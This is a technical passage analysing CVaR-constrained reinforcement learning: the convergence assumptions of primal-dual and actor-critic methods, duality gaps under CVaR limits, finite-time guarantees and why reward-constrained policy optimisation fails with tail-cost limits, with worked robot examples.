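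The proof also assumes that the settled policy is a Lipschitz function of λ, but in the three-policy example the minimiser jumps from A to B at λ = 1.5. A policy with continuous parameters can jump too if a local minimum disappears as λ changes and θ moves to another one.

If all three variables converge and λ ends below its cap, the final policy still satisfies the CVaR limit, even if it is not a local minimum. The proof does not establish that the variables always converge or that the resulting policy is locally optimal.

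### Are the assumptions of Theorem 7 realistic?

Some of the conditions are easy to satisfy. Episodes must have bounded length, which a time-out ensures, although the state should then include a clock because the time-out depends on elapsed time. The action probabilities must be smooth functions of θ. This excludes neural networks whose activation functions have kinks, but smooth alternatives exist. The projections keep all three variables bounded.

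Strict feasibility, the assumption that some policy keeps H strictly below d, is harder to check. For a limit on expected cost, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) notes that it can be checked by solving one unconstrained problem, which is to optimise the constraint alone and ignore the objective. The equivalent here is to minimise the CVaR, which is itself difficult.

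Strict feasibility is also too weak for the proof, because it does not keep λ bounded. On the plateau in the previous section, where 15 of 20 episodes have a cost of 12, λ can grow without bound if the costly episodes score better on the objective, even though a policy that satisfies the constraint exists elsewhere.

### What does the actor-critic version assume?

Theorem 12 extends the same claim to the actor-critic algorithms, which update the policy after every step instead of after a batch of episodes. Their critic estimates the expected cost from the current state onwards. The CVaR penalty complicates this estimate because it depends on the total cost of the episode, so at the same position in the warehouse, the expected penalty is higher after much damage than after none.

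Chow and colleagues therefore use an augmented state (x, s), where s is the part of the threshold ν that the episode has not yet used. It starts at ν and becomes (s − D)/γ after a step with constraint cost D. An episode that ends with a negative s has exceeded ν and incurs a final cost of λ(−s)/(1 − α). For fixed ν and λ, this makes the Lagrangian an ordinary expected cost plus a constant, so a critic can estimate it.

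The theorem assumes that the critic's error vanishes. The critic estimates cost as a weighted sum of features of the augmented state, and its estimates for successive states must become consistent with the costs between them. At γ = 0.95, an inconsistency of 0.1 permits an error of up to 2 in the estimated cost. One feature per state would allow perfect estimates, but the theorem also assumes that no weighted sum of the features equals 1 in every state, which rules this out. The features must therefore be fewer than the states and still represent the policies' costs exactly in the limit, which is rarely possible in practice.

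One version of the algorithm also estimates the slope in ν at every step by comparing the critic's estimates at ν + Δ and ν − Δ. Δ must shrink to zero, but slowly, because dividing by a small Δ magnifies the noise. Chow and colleagues state the limit on how fast Δ may shrink in terms of the step size of θ, but their proof applies it to the larger step size of ν. With a ν step of k^−0.6, Δ must then shrink more slowly than k^−0.1, so at k = 10,000 it is still at least about 0.4 of its starting value. The critic's error must shrink to zero faster than Δ does.

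The theorem's most serious assumption is that the samples come from the discounted occupation measure, which gives step k of an episode the weight (1 − γ)γ^k. At γ = 0.95, step 60 has about 1/22 of the weight of step 0, but a program that follows the policy, as the printed algorithm does, visits both equally often. The successive states it visits also depend on each other, so the noise no longer has mean zero given the past.

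The printed algorithm also updates λ at every step. It adds ν − d each time but adds the excess over ν only when an episode ends, with a weight that suits the discounted occupation measure. For a program that follows the policy through episodes of 60 steps, these updates would overstate the excess about sevenfold relative to ν − d, which would make the policy too cautious. Chow and colleagues suggest a different weight for programs that follow the policy. That weight is correct if λ changes once per episode, but if λ changes at every step, the updates add ν − d 61 times for each time they add the excess. They acknowledge that the problem affects all discounted actor-critic algorithms with likelihood-ratio gradients, and that they know of no rigorous convergence analysis for samples drawn by following the policy. Theorem 12 therefore does not cover the algorithm as most people would run it.

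### What do the theorems leave open?

Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence, and convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose that λ starts at zero, its step size is 1/k, and policy A, which violates the limit by 2, remains the minimiser until λ is large enough for policy B to replace it. With delivery times in minutes, λ has to pass 1.5, which it does at the first update. With delivery times in seconds, it has to pass 90, which takes about 2 × 10^19 updates. A step size of 60/k would remove the difference, but the theorem gives the same guarantee for both schedules.

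The theorems also don't guarantee that policies satisfy the limit during training. In this example, every policy before the switch to B violates the limit. Ding and colleagues object to asymptotic results because a method can converge asymptotically and still oscillate and overshoot for any finite time. They add that two-timescale methods are sensitive to their settings and hard to tune.

The theorems also exclude constant step sizes, which are common in practice. With a constant step, the noise in the updates does not vanish, so the variables can at best fluctuate around a resting point. Finally, even a complete proof of local optimality would not rule out a much better policy elsewhere in Θ.

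### Finite-time results

More recent work has proved convergence rates, mostly for limits on expected cost, and many of these rates apply to an average over the run. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of NPG-PD, a method from 2020 with such a guarantee for a single constraint and exact gradients. To use the guarantee, one has to store every policy from the run and pick one at random for each episode. The chosen policy may violate the limit badly if other policies are far enough below the limit to offset it.

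For CVaR, even this compensation can fail. Suppose one policy has a cost of 10 in a fifth of its episodes and 0 in the rest, while another always has a cost of 6. At α = 0.9 their CVaRs are 10 and 6, so their average meets a limit of 8. But if each policy runs half the time, a tenth of all episodes have a cost of 10, so the mixture's CVaR is 10. The CVaR of a mixture is never below the average of the policies' CVaRs, because H(ν) averages over the policies only when they share the same ν.

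A last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy itself. Ding and colleagues proved what they believe is the first such guarantee with a convergence rate for CMDP methods that update the policy and the multiplier together, using the same constant step size. They add a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a quadratic penalty on λ. These terms give the modified problem a single saddle point, and the updates contract towards it. Their weight must be small because they also shift the saddle point away from the original one. The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ iterations to bring both the loss in the objective and the constraint violation below ε, or a million at ε = 0.1 before constants and logarithms. Tightening the constraint slightly can remove the remaining violation.

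*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) improved this to about 1/ε⁵ with one policy step per multiplier step, and to 1/ε^3.5 if the run starts from a policy that is already nearly optimal for the initial multiplier. At ε = 0.1, the second bound is about 3,000 gradient evaluations, again ignoring constants. Timescale separation lowers the 3.5 exponent further. With K policy steps per multiplier step, it becomes 2 + 3/2^K, so most of the benefit comes from the first few extra steps. The exponent is 2.75 with two policy steps and about 2.4 with three.

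Lu and colleagues also avoid the assumption, common in earlier proofs, that an episode can start in any state. Chow and colleagues use a single starting state, which would violate it. Lu and colleagues list this assumption as a requirement for the 1/ε⁶ result, but Ding and colleagues say that their method does without it.

Both papers treat only expected costs, but part of their analysis should carry over to CVaR. For a fixed ν, the condition H(ν) ≤ d limits the expected value of (J − ν)+, which is an ordinary expected cost in the augmented state. The guarantees should then apply to the search for a policy and a multiplier at that ν, provided the policy can depend on s and some policy keeps H(ν) strictly below d. They do not cover Algorithm 1, which learns ν at the same time.

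Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) prove a finite-time bound with CVaR constraints in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, but they apply the CVaR to the costs of single steps, not to the total cost of an episode. The difference can be large. Suppose two robots run episodes of 60 steps. The first causes damage of 1 at six steps of every episode. The second causes damage of 1 at every step in a tenth of its episodes and none in the rest. A tenth of all steps cause damage for either robot, so without discounting the CVaR per step is 1 for both at α = 0.9. The CVaR of the episode total is 6 for the first robot and 60 for the second.

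The bound also assumes a solver that returns a nearly optimal policy for any multiplier and VaR parameter. With noisy gradients, the method needs up to the order of 1/ε⁸ iterations, each with its own call to the solver, to bring the VaR parameter close to a stationary point. Any fixed error in the solver limits how close the parameter can get. The algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from the run, so the guarantee does not apply to the last iterate. In experiments with constant step sizes and careful tuning, Lee and colleagues found that the multiplier and the VaR parameter eventually oscillated around steady values.

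## Can the Lagrangian problem miss the best constrained policy?

For each λ, the Lagrangian L has a lowest value over all policies and all ν. The highest of these minima is the dual value, which is the best lower bound on the constrained cost that a Lagrangian method can certify. It never exceeds the objective cost of a policy that satisfies the limit, because such a policy has a penalty term of zero or less. The duality gap is the best constrained value minus the dual value. If the gap is positive, L has no saddle point over all policies, although it may have a local one. Limits on expected cost have no gap under mild conditions, but limits on CVaR can have one.

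### Why limits on expected cost have no gap

If policy B in the first section's robot example took 16 minutes instead of 13, it would still be the best of the three policies under the limit of 8, but no λ would select it. Policy A takes 10 minutes and has a constraint cost of 10, and policy C takes 20 minutes and has a constraint cost of 6. L is therefore 10 + 2λ for A, 16 for B and 20 − 2λ for C. The smaller of A's and C's values is never above 15, so B never minimises L. The dual value is 15, at λ = 2.5, so the gap is 1.

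Randomising closes this gap if the limit applies to the mean constraint cost. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between A and C for that episode. Its mean delivery time is then 15 minutes and its mean constraint cost is 8. The best constrained value falls to 15, which equals the dual value.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for limits on expected discounted cost. They assume that the reward and cost at each step are bounded, that some policy satisfies every limit strictly, and that the search covers all policies, not just those a particular network can represent.

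Their proof examines how the best constrained value changes with the limit. If this value is a convex function of the limit, a standard theorem rules out a duality gap. To show convexity, they use the occupation measure, which records how much discounted time a policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected costs are linear in this measure, and an older result of Borkar shows that the average of two policies' occupation measures is itself the occupation measure of some policy. Suppose one policy is the best for a limit of 6 and another is the best for a limit of 10. The policy whose measure is halfway between theirs satisfies a limit of 8, and its objective cost is the average of theirs. The best value at 8 is therefore no higher than the average of the best values at 6 and 10, as convexity requires.

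A zero gap means that the two values agree, but minimising L can still return the wrong policy. At λ = 2.5, A and C both minimise L, but A violates the limit by 2 and C takes 5 minutes longer than the coin toss.

Paternain and colleagues also bound the loss from using a parametrised policy. If the parametrisation can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the loss is at most (B₀ + λB)ε/(1 − γ), where B₀ and B bound the objective and constraint rewards of a single step, and λ is the optimal multiplier of a slightly tightened problem. With B₀, B and λ all equal to 1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.4, while returns can reach 20.

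They concede that most networks do not meet this condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action distribution. Such a network cannot represent a choice between two very different actions. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal without crossing an unsafe bridge, with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they minimised the Lagrangian exactly, but it grew when they grouped states into coarse cells that shared one set of action probabilities.

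### What happens to CVaR when policies are mixed?

For each ν, H(ν) is linear in the mixing weight p. The CVaR is the minimum of H(ν) over ν, so it is concave in p. The CVaR of a mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of the policies' CVaRs.

Suppose A always causes damage of 10 and C always causes damage of 6. At α = 0.9, the worst tenth of the coin-tossing robot's episodes all come from A, so its CVaR is 10, not 8. The coin toss now violates the limit, and B is again the best policy that satisfies it. The dual value is still 15, so the gap of 1 remains.

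This is consistent with the convexity of CVaR for portfolios. An investor who splits money equally between two assets bears half of each asset's loss in every outcome, but a robot that chooses between two policies by tossing a coin bears the full cost of the chosen policy.

The occupation measure also loses information needed to compute the CVaR. For example, suppose a robot has an undiscounted two-step task in which one action costs 1 and the other 0. If it tosses a coin once and repeats the chosen action, its total cost is 0 or 2 with equal probability. If it tosses a new coin at each step, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. Each action has probability ½ at each step in both cases, so the expected total costs are equal. But at α = 0.5 the CVaR is 2 with one toss and 1.5 with two.

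### Can mixing use up slack in the limit?

Chow and colleagues suggest mixing policies to lower the mean cost. In one of their tests, with a CVaR limit of 3, the constrained policy had a mean cost of 2.00 and a CVaR of 2.00. The risk-neutral policy, trained without the limit, had a mean cost of 1.18 and a CVaR of 4.46. They argue that because the mean and the CVaR are both convex, a linear combination of the two policies can have a CVaR of exactly 3 and a lower mean cost than the constrained policy.

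If the combination means choosing one policy at random for each episode, the conclusion is right, but not for the reason given. Some mixture has a CVaR of exactly 3 because the CVaR changes continuously with the weight. But the CVaR is concave in the weight, so linear interpolation underestimates it. The weight p on the risk-neutral policy must therefore satisfy 4.46p + 2.00(1 − p) ≤ 3, so p is at most about 0.41 and the mean cost is at least about 1.66.

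The usable weight is probably lower than 0.41. At p = 0.41, the risk-neutral policy's worst 5% of episodes make up only about 2% of all episodes, while the tail at α = 0.95 covers 5% of them. Any other risk-neutral episodes with a cost above 2 would help fill the rest of the tail and push the CVaR above 3. A designer would therefore have to simulate the mixture and lower p until it met the constraint. Averaging the two policies' parameters instead of mixing the policies would produce a third policy, to which none of these bounds apply.

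### A gap with only two policies

Let α = 0.9 and d = 5. Policy A has an objective cost of 0 and always has a constraint cost of 10. Policy B has an objective cost of 1 and a constraint cost of 0. The robot chooses A with probability p at the start of each episode, so its expected objective cost is 1 − p.

If p is at most 0.1, all the A episodes fit into the worst tenth and the CVaR is 10p/0.1 = 100p. For larger p, the worst tenth contains only A episodes and the CVaR is 10. The limit of 5 therefore requires p ≤ 0.05, and the best constrained value is 0.95.

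For a given λ, with ν at its best value, L is 1 − p + λ(CVaR − 5). This is concave in p, so its minimum is at p = 0 or p = 1. Pure B gives 1 − 5λ and pure A gives 5λ. The smaller of these is highest at λ = 0.1, where both equal 0.5. The dual value is 0.5 and the gap is 0.45. The values of L at λ = 0.1 show how far the best constrained policy is from being a minimiser:

| p | Objective cost | CVaR | L at λ = 0.1 |
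|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |

An algorithm that minimises L exactly before each update of λ would switch between the two pure policies. When λ is below 0.1, it selects A, which exceeds the limit by 5, so λ rises. When λ is above 0.1, it selects B, which is 5 below the limit, so λ falls. Averaging over the run does not help, because using A half the time gives a CVaR of 10. Keeping only the iterates that satisfy the limit would leave B, whose objective cost is only 0.05 above the best possible, so the gap of 0.45 is a poor guide to how much the designer would lose.

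The gap disappears when ν is fixed at 0. H(0) is 100p for every p, so L is 1 − p + λ(100p − 5). At λ = 0.01 the terms in p cancel and L is 0.95 for every p. The dual value at this ν is therefore 0.95, the same as the best constrained value.

The point ν = 0, p = 0.05, λ = 0.01 is also a local saddle point of the full problem. At this λ, small changes in ν and p cannot bring L below 0.95, and because H is exactly 5, changing λ does not change L. A larger move, to ν = 10 and p = 1, lowers L to 0.05. A local method can therefore find a policy that exact minimisation would miss.

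Whether it does so depends partly on the starting point. If p starts above 0.1 and ν has settled at 10, the CVaR is 10 for every nearby p, and the objective pushes p towards 1. This is the same kind of plateau as in the earlier untrained-policy example. Even near the saddle point, L is flat in p at λ = 0.01, so nothing in L pulls p towards 0.05, and simple gradient updates tend to circle the saddle point. A small bonus for randomness, like the one Ding and colleagues use, would give L some curvature there.

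### Keeping the VaR parameter outside the exchange

Lee and colleagues build a general method on the observation that the gap closes when ν is fixed. They treat a family of risk measures called optimised certainty equivalents. In terms of costs, each has the form

min over ν of ν + E[g(J − ν)],

where the function g determines how strongly large costs count. Choosing g(u) = u gives the mean, and g(u) = (u)+/(1 − α) gives the CVaR.

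They apply the risk measure to the cost D of a single step, drawn from the occupation measure. For a fixed ν, the constraint then limits an ordinary expected cost, with per-step cost ν + (D − ν)+/(1 − α). If some policy satisfies the limit strictly at that ν, the theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies, and swapping the minimum over policies with the maximum over λ does not change the value.

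The minimum over ν has to stay on the outside. Lee and colleagues therefore solve

min over ν of max over λ of min over policies of L,

whereas the Lagrangian problem of Chow and colleagues takes the maximum over λ first and then minimises over ν and the policy together. Lee and colleagues call their version a partial Lagrangian relaxation. It has the same value as the constrained problem if the best ν lies in an interval throughout which some policy satisfies the limit strictly. With a parametrised policy, the error is of the order of ε/(1 − γ), as for expected costs.

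In the two-policy example, this order of operations gives the right answer. At ν = 4, the constraint 4 + 60p ≤ 5 allows p up to 1/60, and the best objective cost is about 0.983. The best cost falls to 0.9625 at ν = 2 and 0.95 at ν = 0. Lowering ν further makes H larger again, so the minimum over ν is 0.95. This example concerns whole episodes. The argument carries over to longer tasks if the policy can depend on the augmented state.

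Lee and colleagues leave open whether strong duality holds without this special treatment of ν. The two-policy example shows that it does not hold in general, even for single steps. In a task with one state, action A has an objective cost of 0 and a constraint cost of 10, and action B has an objective cost of 1 and a constraint cost of 0. If the policy chooses A with probability p at every step, the occupation measure puts weight p on a constraint cost of 10. The expected objective cost per step is 1 − p and the CVaR is the smaller of 100p and 10, as before, so the gap is again 0.45. The objective here is an ordinary mean, which their framework permits.

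### The algorithm and its tests

The algorithm repeats three operations. It calls a standard reinforcement learning solver to find a good policy for the current λ and ν. It then runs that policy for a batch of episodes, and finally uses them to take one gradient step in λ and one in ν. The solver needs no modification, because for fixed λ and ν the penalty is just a change to the reward of each step:

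reward − λ(ν + (D − ν)+/(1 − α) − d).

The convergence bound described earlier is weaker than the duality result because a stationary point in ν may not be the best ν. The designer also does not know in advance which interval of ν satisfies the condition, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonable guess. The experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the solver, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The implementation alternates PPO updates on one batch of experience with a single step in λ and ν.

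They tested the method on simulated robots from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with small random disturbances added to every action. The tail was the worst 30% of steps, so α was 0.7. In four navigation tasks, the constraint cost was 1 for each step that broke a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and the limit was 0. These are the averages over the last ten episodes:

| Task | Cost, PPO alone | Cost, with limit | Reward, PPO alone | Reward, with limit |
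|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The method eliminated violations in all four tasks. Reward fell a lot in Button, fell less in Circle and Goal, and rose in Push. However, these tasks cannot show the benefit of a CVaR limit over a limit on the mean. When costs are never negative, a limit of 0 on either one requires practically every step to have a cost of 0. The duality theorem does not cover these tasks either, since no policy can have a CVaR strictly below 0.

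Speed limits for four walking, running and swimming robots are a better test, because speed varies continuously. Lee and colleagues set each limit at half the robot's top speed under ordinary PPO. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and found that ν matched the speed exceeded in 30% of steps, so the algorithm had found the VaR. Rewards also became steadier as training progressed.

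The baseline was unconstrained PPO, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a CVaR limit from that of a limit on mean speed. Training took up to 18 million steps, and the step sizes for λ and ν were tuned over a range from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷.

### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

Treating the CVaR as an expected cost under a pessimistic model also helps explain the gap. In the batch of 20 episodes from the first section, each episode has a probability of 1/20. Suppose an adversary may multiply these probabilities by any factors from 0 to 1/(1 − α) = 10, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. The expected cost is highest when the episodes that cost 8 and 12 each have a probability of 1/2 and the rest have zero. It is then 10, which is the CVaR.

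*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this idea to sequential decisions. At each step, an adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any episode must not exceed 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.9, the adversary can make one bad event ten times as likely, or two successive events about 3.2 times as likely each. According to Proposition 1, the highest expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR. A policy that satisfies a CVaR limit therefore keeps its expected cost within that limit for every model error up to this size.

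The printed proposition lets each factor depend only on the current state and the next one. This is not always enough, because whether an episode belongs to the tail depends on its accumulated cost. Suppose an episode is three fair coin tosses, each of which costs 1 on heads. At α = 0.5, the tail contains the episodes with at least two heads. After tails and then heads, the adversary must force another head, but after two heads it need not. The equality holds if the factors may depend on the whole history, or if the state includes the accumulated cost.

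The adversary also explains why mixing raises the CVaR. When the robot in the two-policy example chooses A with probability 0.05, the adversary can raise this probability to 0.5, and the expected constraint cost becomes 5. If the robot always chooses A, the adversary can't raise the probability because it is already 1. Randomising between policies adds a random event whose probability the adversary can change. The objective still uses the true probability of 0.05, so the objective and the constraint depend on different occupation measures.

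A similar mismatch arises when a policy must meet its limits under every model in a given set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent receives the objective reward in the first state and the constraint reward in the second, and one action moves it from the first to the second with an uncertain probability. The worst case for the objective is a high probability of moving, while the worst case for the constraint is a low one.

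Suppose the probability of moving lies between 0.25 and 0.75, γ is 0.5, and the constraint return must be at least 0.1. Their formulas then give a best constrained return of about 1.727 and a dual value of about 1.755, which is higher because this problem maximises rewards. The gap of about 0.027 disappears if the probability is known exactly.

This result does not transfer directly to CVaR, because Ma and colleagues mainly consider models that can be at their worst at every step, while the adversary behind the CVaR has a single budget for the whole episode. They also point out that Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved strong duality for robust problems over a different policy space, and that a primal-dual algorithm may still converge when there is a duality gap.

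Ma and colleagues avoid this question with an algorithm that has no multiplier. When the policy satisfies every limit to within a tolerance, the algorithm improves the objective. Otherwise, it reduces the violation of one of the limits. They prove that after on the order of 1/ε² iterations, the gap to the best constrained value is at most ε plus an error that grows with the size of the model set. Further training cannot remove this error.

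## Can reward-constrained policy optimisation enforce a CVaR limit?

Reward-constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) is a primal-dual method for neural-network policies. It subtracts λ times a per-step penalty from the reward and trains the policy with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) proposed it in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* to replace penalty weights that designers tune by hand. RCPO accepts many kinds of limit, but adding a CVaR limit in the obvious way can push the policy towards a worse tail. Fixing this requires most of the techniques that Chow and colleagues use.

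### One critic for reward and penalty

A critic can learn step by step to estimate a discounted sum, but not some other quantities that a designer may want to limit, such as the average torque of a robot's motors or the probability of a crash. Without a critic, the policy has to learn from whole-episode totals, which are noisier.

Tessler and colleagues therefore separate two quantities. The true constraint C can be any function of the penalties in an episode, and its expected value must not exceed d. The guiding penalty is the discounted sum of a per-step penalty c. The policy learns only from the guiding penalty, through the penalised reward

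r − λc,

while λ responds only to the true constraint. Each episode runs as follows:

1. The actor chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward r and a penalty c.
2. The critic moves its estimate for the current state towards r − λc plus γ times its estimate for the next state.
3. The actor makes the action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was worse.
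4. At the end of the episode, the algorithm computes C from the complete episode, adds a small multiple of C − d to λ, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative.

The last step is a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses simulated outcomes directly, without a critic. For example, suppose λ is 0.5 and the limit on average torque is 0.25. A timestep with a reward of 1 and a torque of 0.4 then has a penalised reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the average torque over the episode is 0.3, a step size of 0.1 raises λ to 0.505.

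Learning should run on three timescales, with the critic fastest, the policy slower and λ slowest. The critic estimates the penalised reward for a particular λ, so each change in λ makes its estimates slightly wrong until the critic adjusts.

### When the guiding penalty and the limit disagree

Suppose a rover may crash in at most 10% of episodes, and c is 1 when it crashes and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 5 adds 0.95 to the guiding penalty and a crash at step 20 adds 0.82. A policy that crashes at step 5 in 10% of episodes satisfies the limit and has an average guiding penalty of 0.095. A policy that crashes at step 20 in 11% of episodes violates the limit but has a lower average guiding penalty of 0.090.

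Theorem 2 of Tessler and colleagues assumes that every local minimum of the guiding penalty satisfies the true limit, which rules out harmful disagreements between the two. Under this assumption, RCPO converges with probability 1 to a fixed point whose policy satisfies the limit. In outline, λ rises while the policy violates the limit, until the penalty outweighs the reward. The policy then approaches a local minimum of the guiding penalty, which satisfies the limit by assumption. The torque limit is a favourable case, because a policy that uses no torque minimises both the guiding penalty and the constrained quantity.

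The argument requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit d. If the lowest attainable cost were exactly d, maximising reward could keep the policy's cost slightly above d at every finite λ, and λ would never converge. The proof also relies on the critic's update contracting towards the correct values, which holds when the values are stored in a table but is not guaranteed for neural networks.

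Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the policy satisfies the limit, whereas Chow and colleagues claim local optimality. RCPO trains the policy to balance reward against the guiding penalty, so the policy may give up reward to delay crashes even though the limit restricts only how often they happen.

If the assumption fails, the guiding penalty is no longer reliable, and Tessler and colleagues suggest estimating the gradient of the true constraint from whole episodes. This restores a consistent Lagrangian but loses the benefit of the critic.

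### The experiments of 2018

The first test was a small grid in which a simulated Mars rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks. Shorter paths passed more rocks, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. The constraint limited the probability of a crash to either 1% or 50%. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with a Lagrangian method that learned from whole episodes, and found that RCPO learned faster and varied less at both limits. They evaluated the policy over 1,024 episodes at a time. At a crash rate of 1%, that sample contains about ten crashes, give or take three, which is too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 1.2%.

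The other tests used six walking, running and swimming robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The limit was an average torque of 25%, and PPO trained the policies for a million steps. The comparison was with PPO at four fixed values of λ: 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The last column shows the best reward that any of these four achieved within the limit:

| Robot | Torque, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0 | Torque, RCPO | Reward, RCPO | Best reward within limit, fixed λ |
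|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94.4 | 24% | 72.7 | 11.7 (λ = 100) |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 3,364.1 | 25.2% | 591.6 | 3,364.1 (λ = 0) |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 2,610.7 | 26% | 1,138.5 | 865.9 (λ = 0.1) |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617.1 | 24.3% | 606.1 | none |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 2,989.5 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | −0.4 (λ = 0.1) |
| Ant | 36.7% | 1,313.1 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 | 1,012.2 (λ = 0.1) |

RCPO brought the torque close to the limit for most robots, but three of the six final values are slightly above it (25.2%, 26% and 26.7%). Tessler and colleagues call these solutions "near feasible". A fixed weight λ does not transfer between tasks. Setting λ to 0.1 cut HalfCheetah's reward to almost nothing, reduced Ant's by less than a quarter, and left Humanoid's torque above the limit. However, the fixed values are at least a factor of 1,000 apart, so the comparison does not show that RCPO would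 beat a carefully tuned fixed λ.

RCPO appears not to have fully converged on Walker2d and Ant. On Walker2d, PPO without any penalty satisfied the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's reward. λ may have risen early in training, when the torque may have been higher, and not fallen again in time. On Ant, RCPO's torque ended at 15.2%, far below the limit. If this were a saddle point, λ would be zero, but PPO with λ = 0 used 36.7%.

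The step sizes make slow convergence plausible. In the robot tests, λ started at 0 with a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If torque is measured as a fraction, a violation of 0.1 adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ to λ, so a million such updates would bring it only to 0.05. To avoid oscillations, Tessler and colleagues repeatedly multiplied the step size by 1 − 10⁻⁹. After a million multiplications it had shrunk by only 0.1%, so it was practically constant throughout the run. Step sizes that shrink by a constant factor also fail one of the theorem's conditions, because their sum is finite (here 500).

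The critic's learning rate was also half the actor's, although the theorem requires the critic to learn faster. Learning rates of different networks are not directly comparable, but this choice does not ensure the required order. The experiments therefore test a practical method with nearly constant step sizes and provide little evidence about the theorem.

None of the tests used a CVaR constraint. The crash limit comes closest, but its cost is always 0 or 1. If a policy crashes with probability p, its expected cost is p and its CVaR is p/(1 − α), capped at 1, so lowering the expected cost never raises the CVaR. When the cost of an episode can take more than two values, lowering the expected cost can raise the CVaR, and the crash limit doesn't test this case.

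### How the obvious extension fails

The obvious extension keeps the penalised reward r − λc and replaces C − d in the λ update with CVaR(J) − d, which the algorithm can estimate from a batch of episodes. Let α = 0.9 and d = 8, and suppose a warehouse robot can follow one of two policies. Policy A scuffs the goods a little on every trip and always has a constraint cost of 4. Policy B causes no damage with probability 0.9 and otherwise has a constraint cost of 20.

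| Policy | Delivery time | Mean constraint cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| B | 10 minutes | 2 | 20 |

Without discounting, the penalised cost is 13 + 4λ for A and 10 + 2λ for B. The robot starts with B, which is faster. B exceeds the CVaR limit by 12, so with a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 1.2 per update. But because B has the lower mean cost, raising λ increases its advantage over A, from 3 minutes at λ = 0 to 27 minutes at λ = 12, and λ keeps rising without ever changing the policy.

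The failure can occur even when B is slower. If A took 10 minutes and B took 13, A would be better on both the objective and the limit, but RCPO would still choose B whenever λ was above 1.5. Setting a high initial λ as a precaution would therefore cause the failure. If λ started at 2, for example, the robot would choose B, the violation would raise λ, and the robot would never return to A.

Randomising between the policies does not help either. If the robot chooses B with probability p, the mean cost is 4 − 2p and the CVaR is 4 + 16p for every p. The limit allows p up to 0.25. Once p exceeds 0.25, λ becomes positive and the penalty pushes p even higher, because the guiding penalty falls by 2 per unit of p while the CVaR rises by 16.

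Theorem 2 excludes this case, because always choosing B minimises the guiding penalty but violates the limit. Raising λ_max, as Chow and colleagues do when λ reaches its cap, would make no difference. In their algorithm and Prashanth's, the policy follows the gradient of the tail cost itself, so once the VaR estimate has settled, a larger λ pushes the policy harder towards a lower tail cost.

### A penalty on the tail

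Making the guiding penalty measure the tail fixes this. The policy and the critic use the augmented state (x, s) of Chow and colleagues, and a final tail cost λ(−s)+/(1 − α) replaces the per-step penalties λc. Without discounting, the average penalty is λ times the second term of H(ν).

With ν = 4, policy A incurs no penalty. Policy B exceeds ν by 16 in a tenth of its episodes and incurs a penalty of 160λ each time, or 16λ on average. A is now the better choice when λ exceeds 3/16, or about 0.19. When λ equals 3/16, the two policies have the same penalised cost, and the minimisers include the best policy within the limit, which uses B in a quarter of the episodes and has a mean delivery time of 12.25 minutes.

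The repair also depends on learning ν. At ν = 1, every A episode exceeds the threshold by 3, so A's average penalty is 30λ, whereas B's is only 19λ. The policy that violates the limit again has the smaller penalty, as it does for every ν below about 2.2. If the robot uses only B, H is 20 at every ν from 0 to 20, so the ν update is zero on average and ν can stay at 1. If the robot still tries A in a tenth of its episodes, 19% of all episodes reach ν, almost twice the tail share. ν then rises towards 4, and B's penalty becomes larger than A's. The algorithm therefore needs some continued exploration, and ν has to settle before the policy has moved too far.

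A single penalty at the end also gives little information about which action caused the excess cost. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) penalises the excess as it occurs. If three steps each have a cost of 3 and the threshold is 4, the accumulated costs are 3, 6 and 9. The excess rises from 0 to 2 to 5, so the penalties are 0, 2λ and 3λ. They add up to 5λ, the same as one penalty at the end, but each is applied at the step that caused it.

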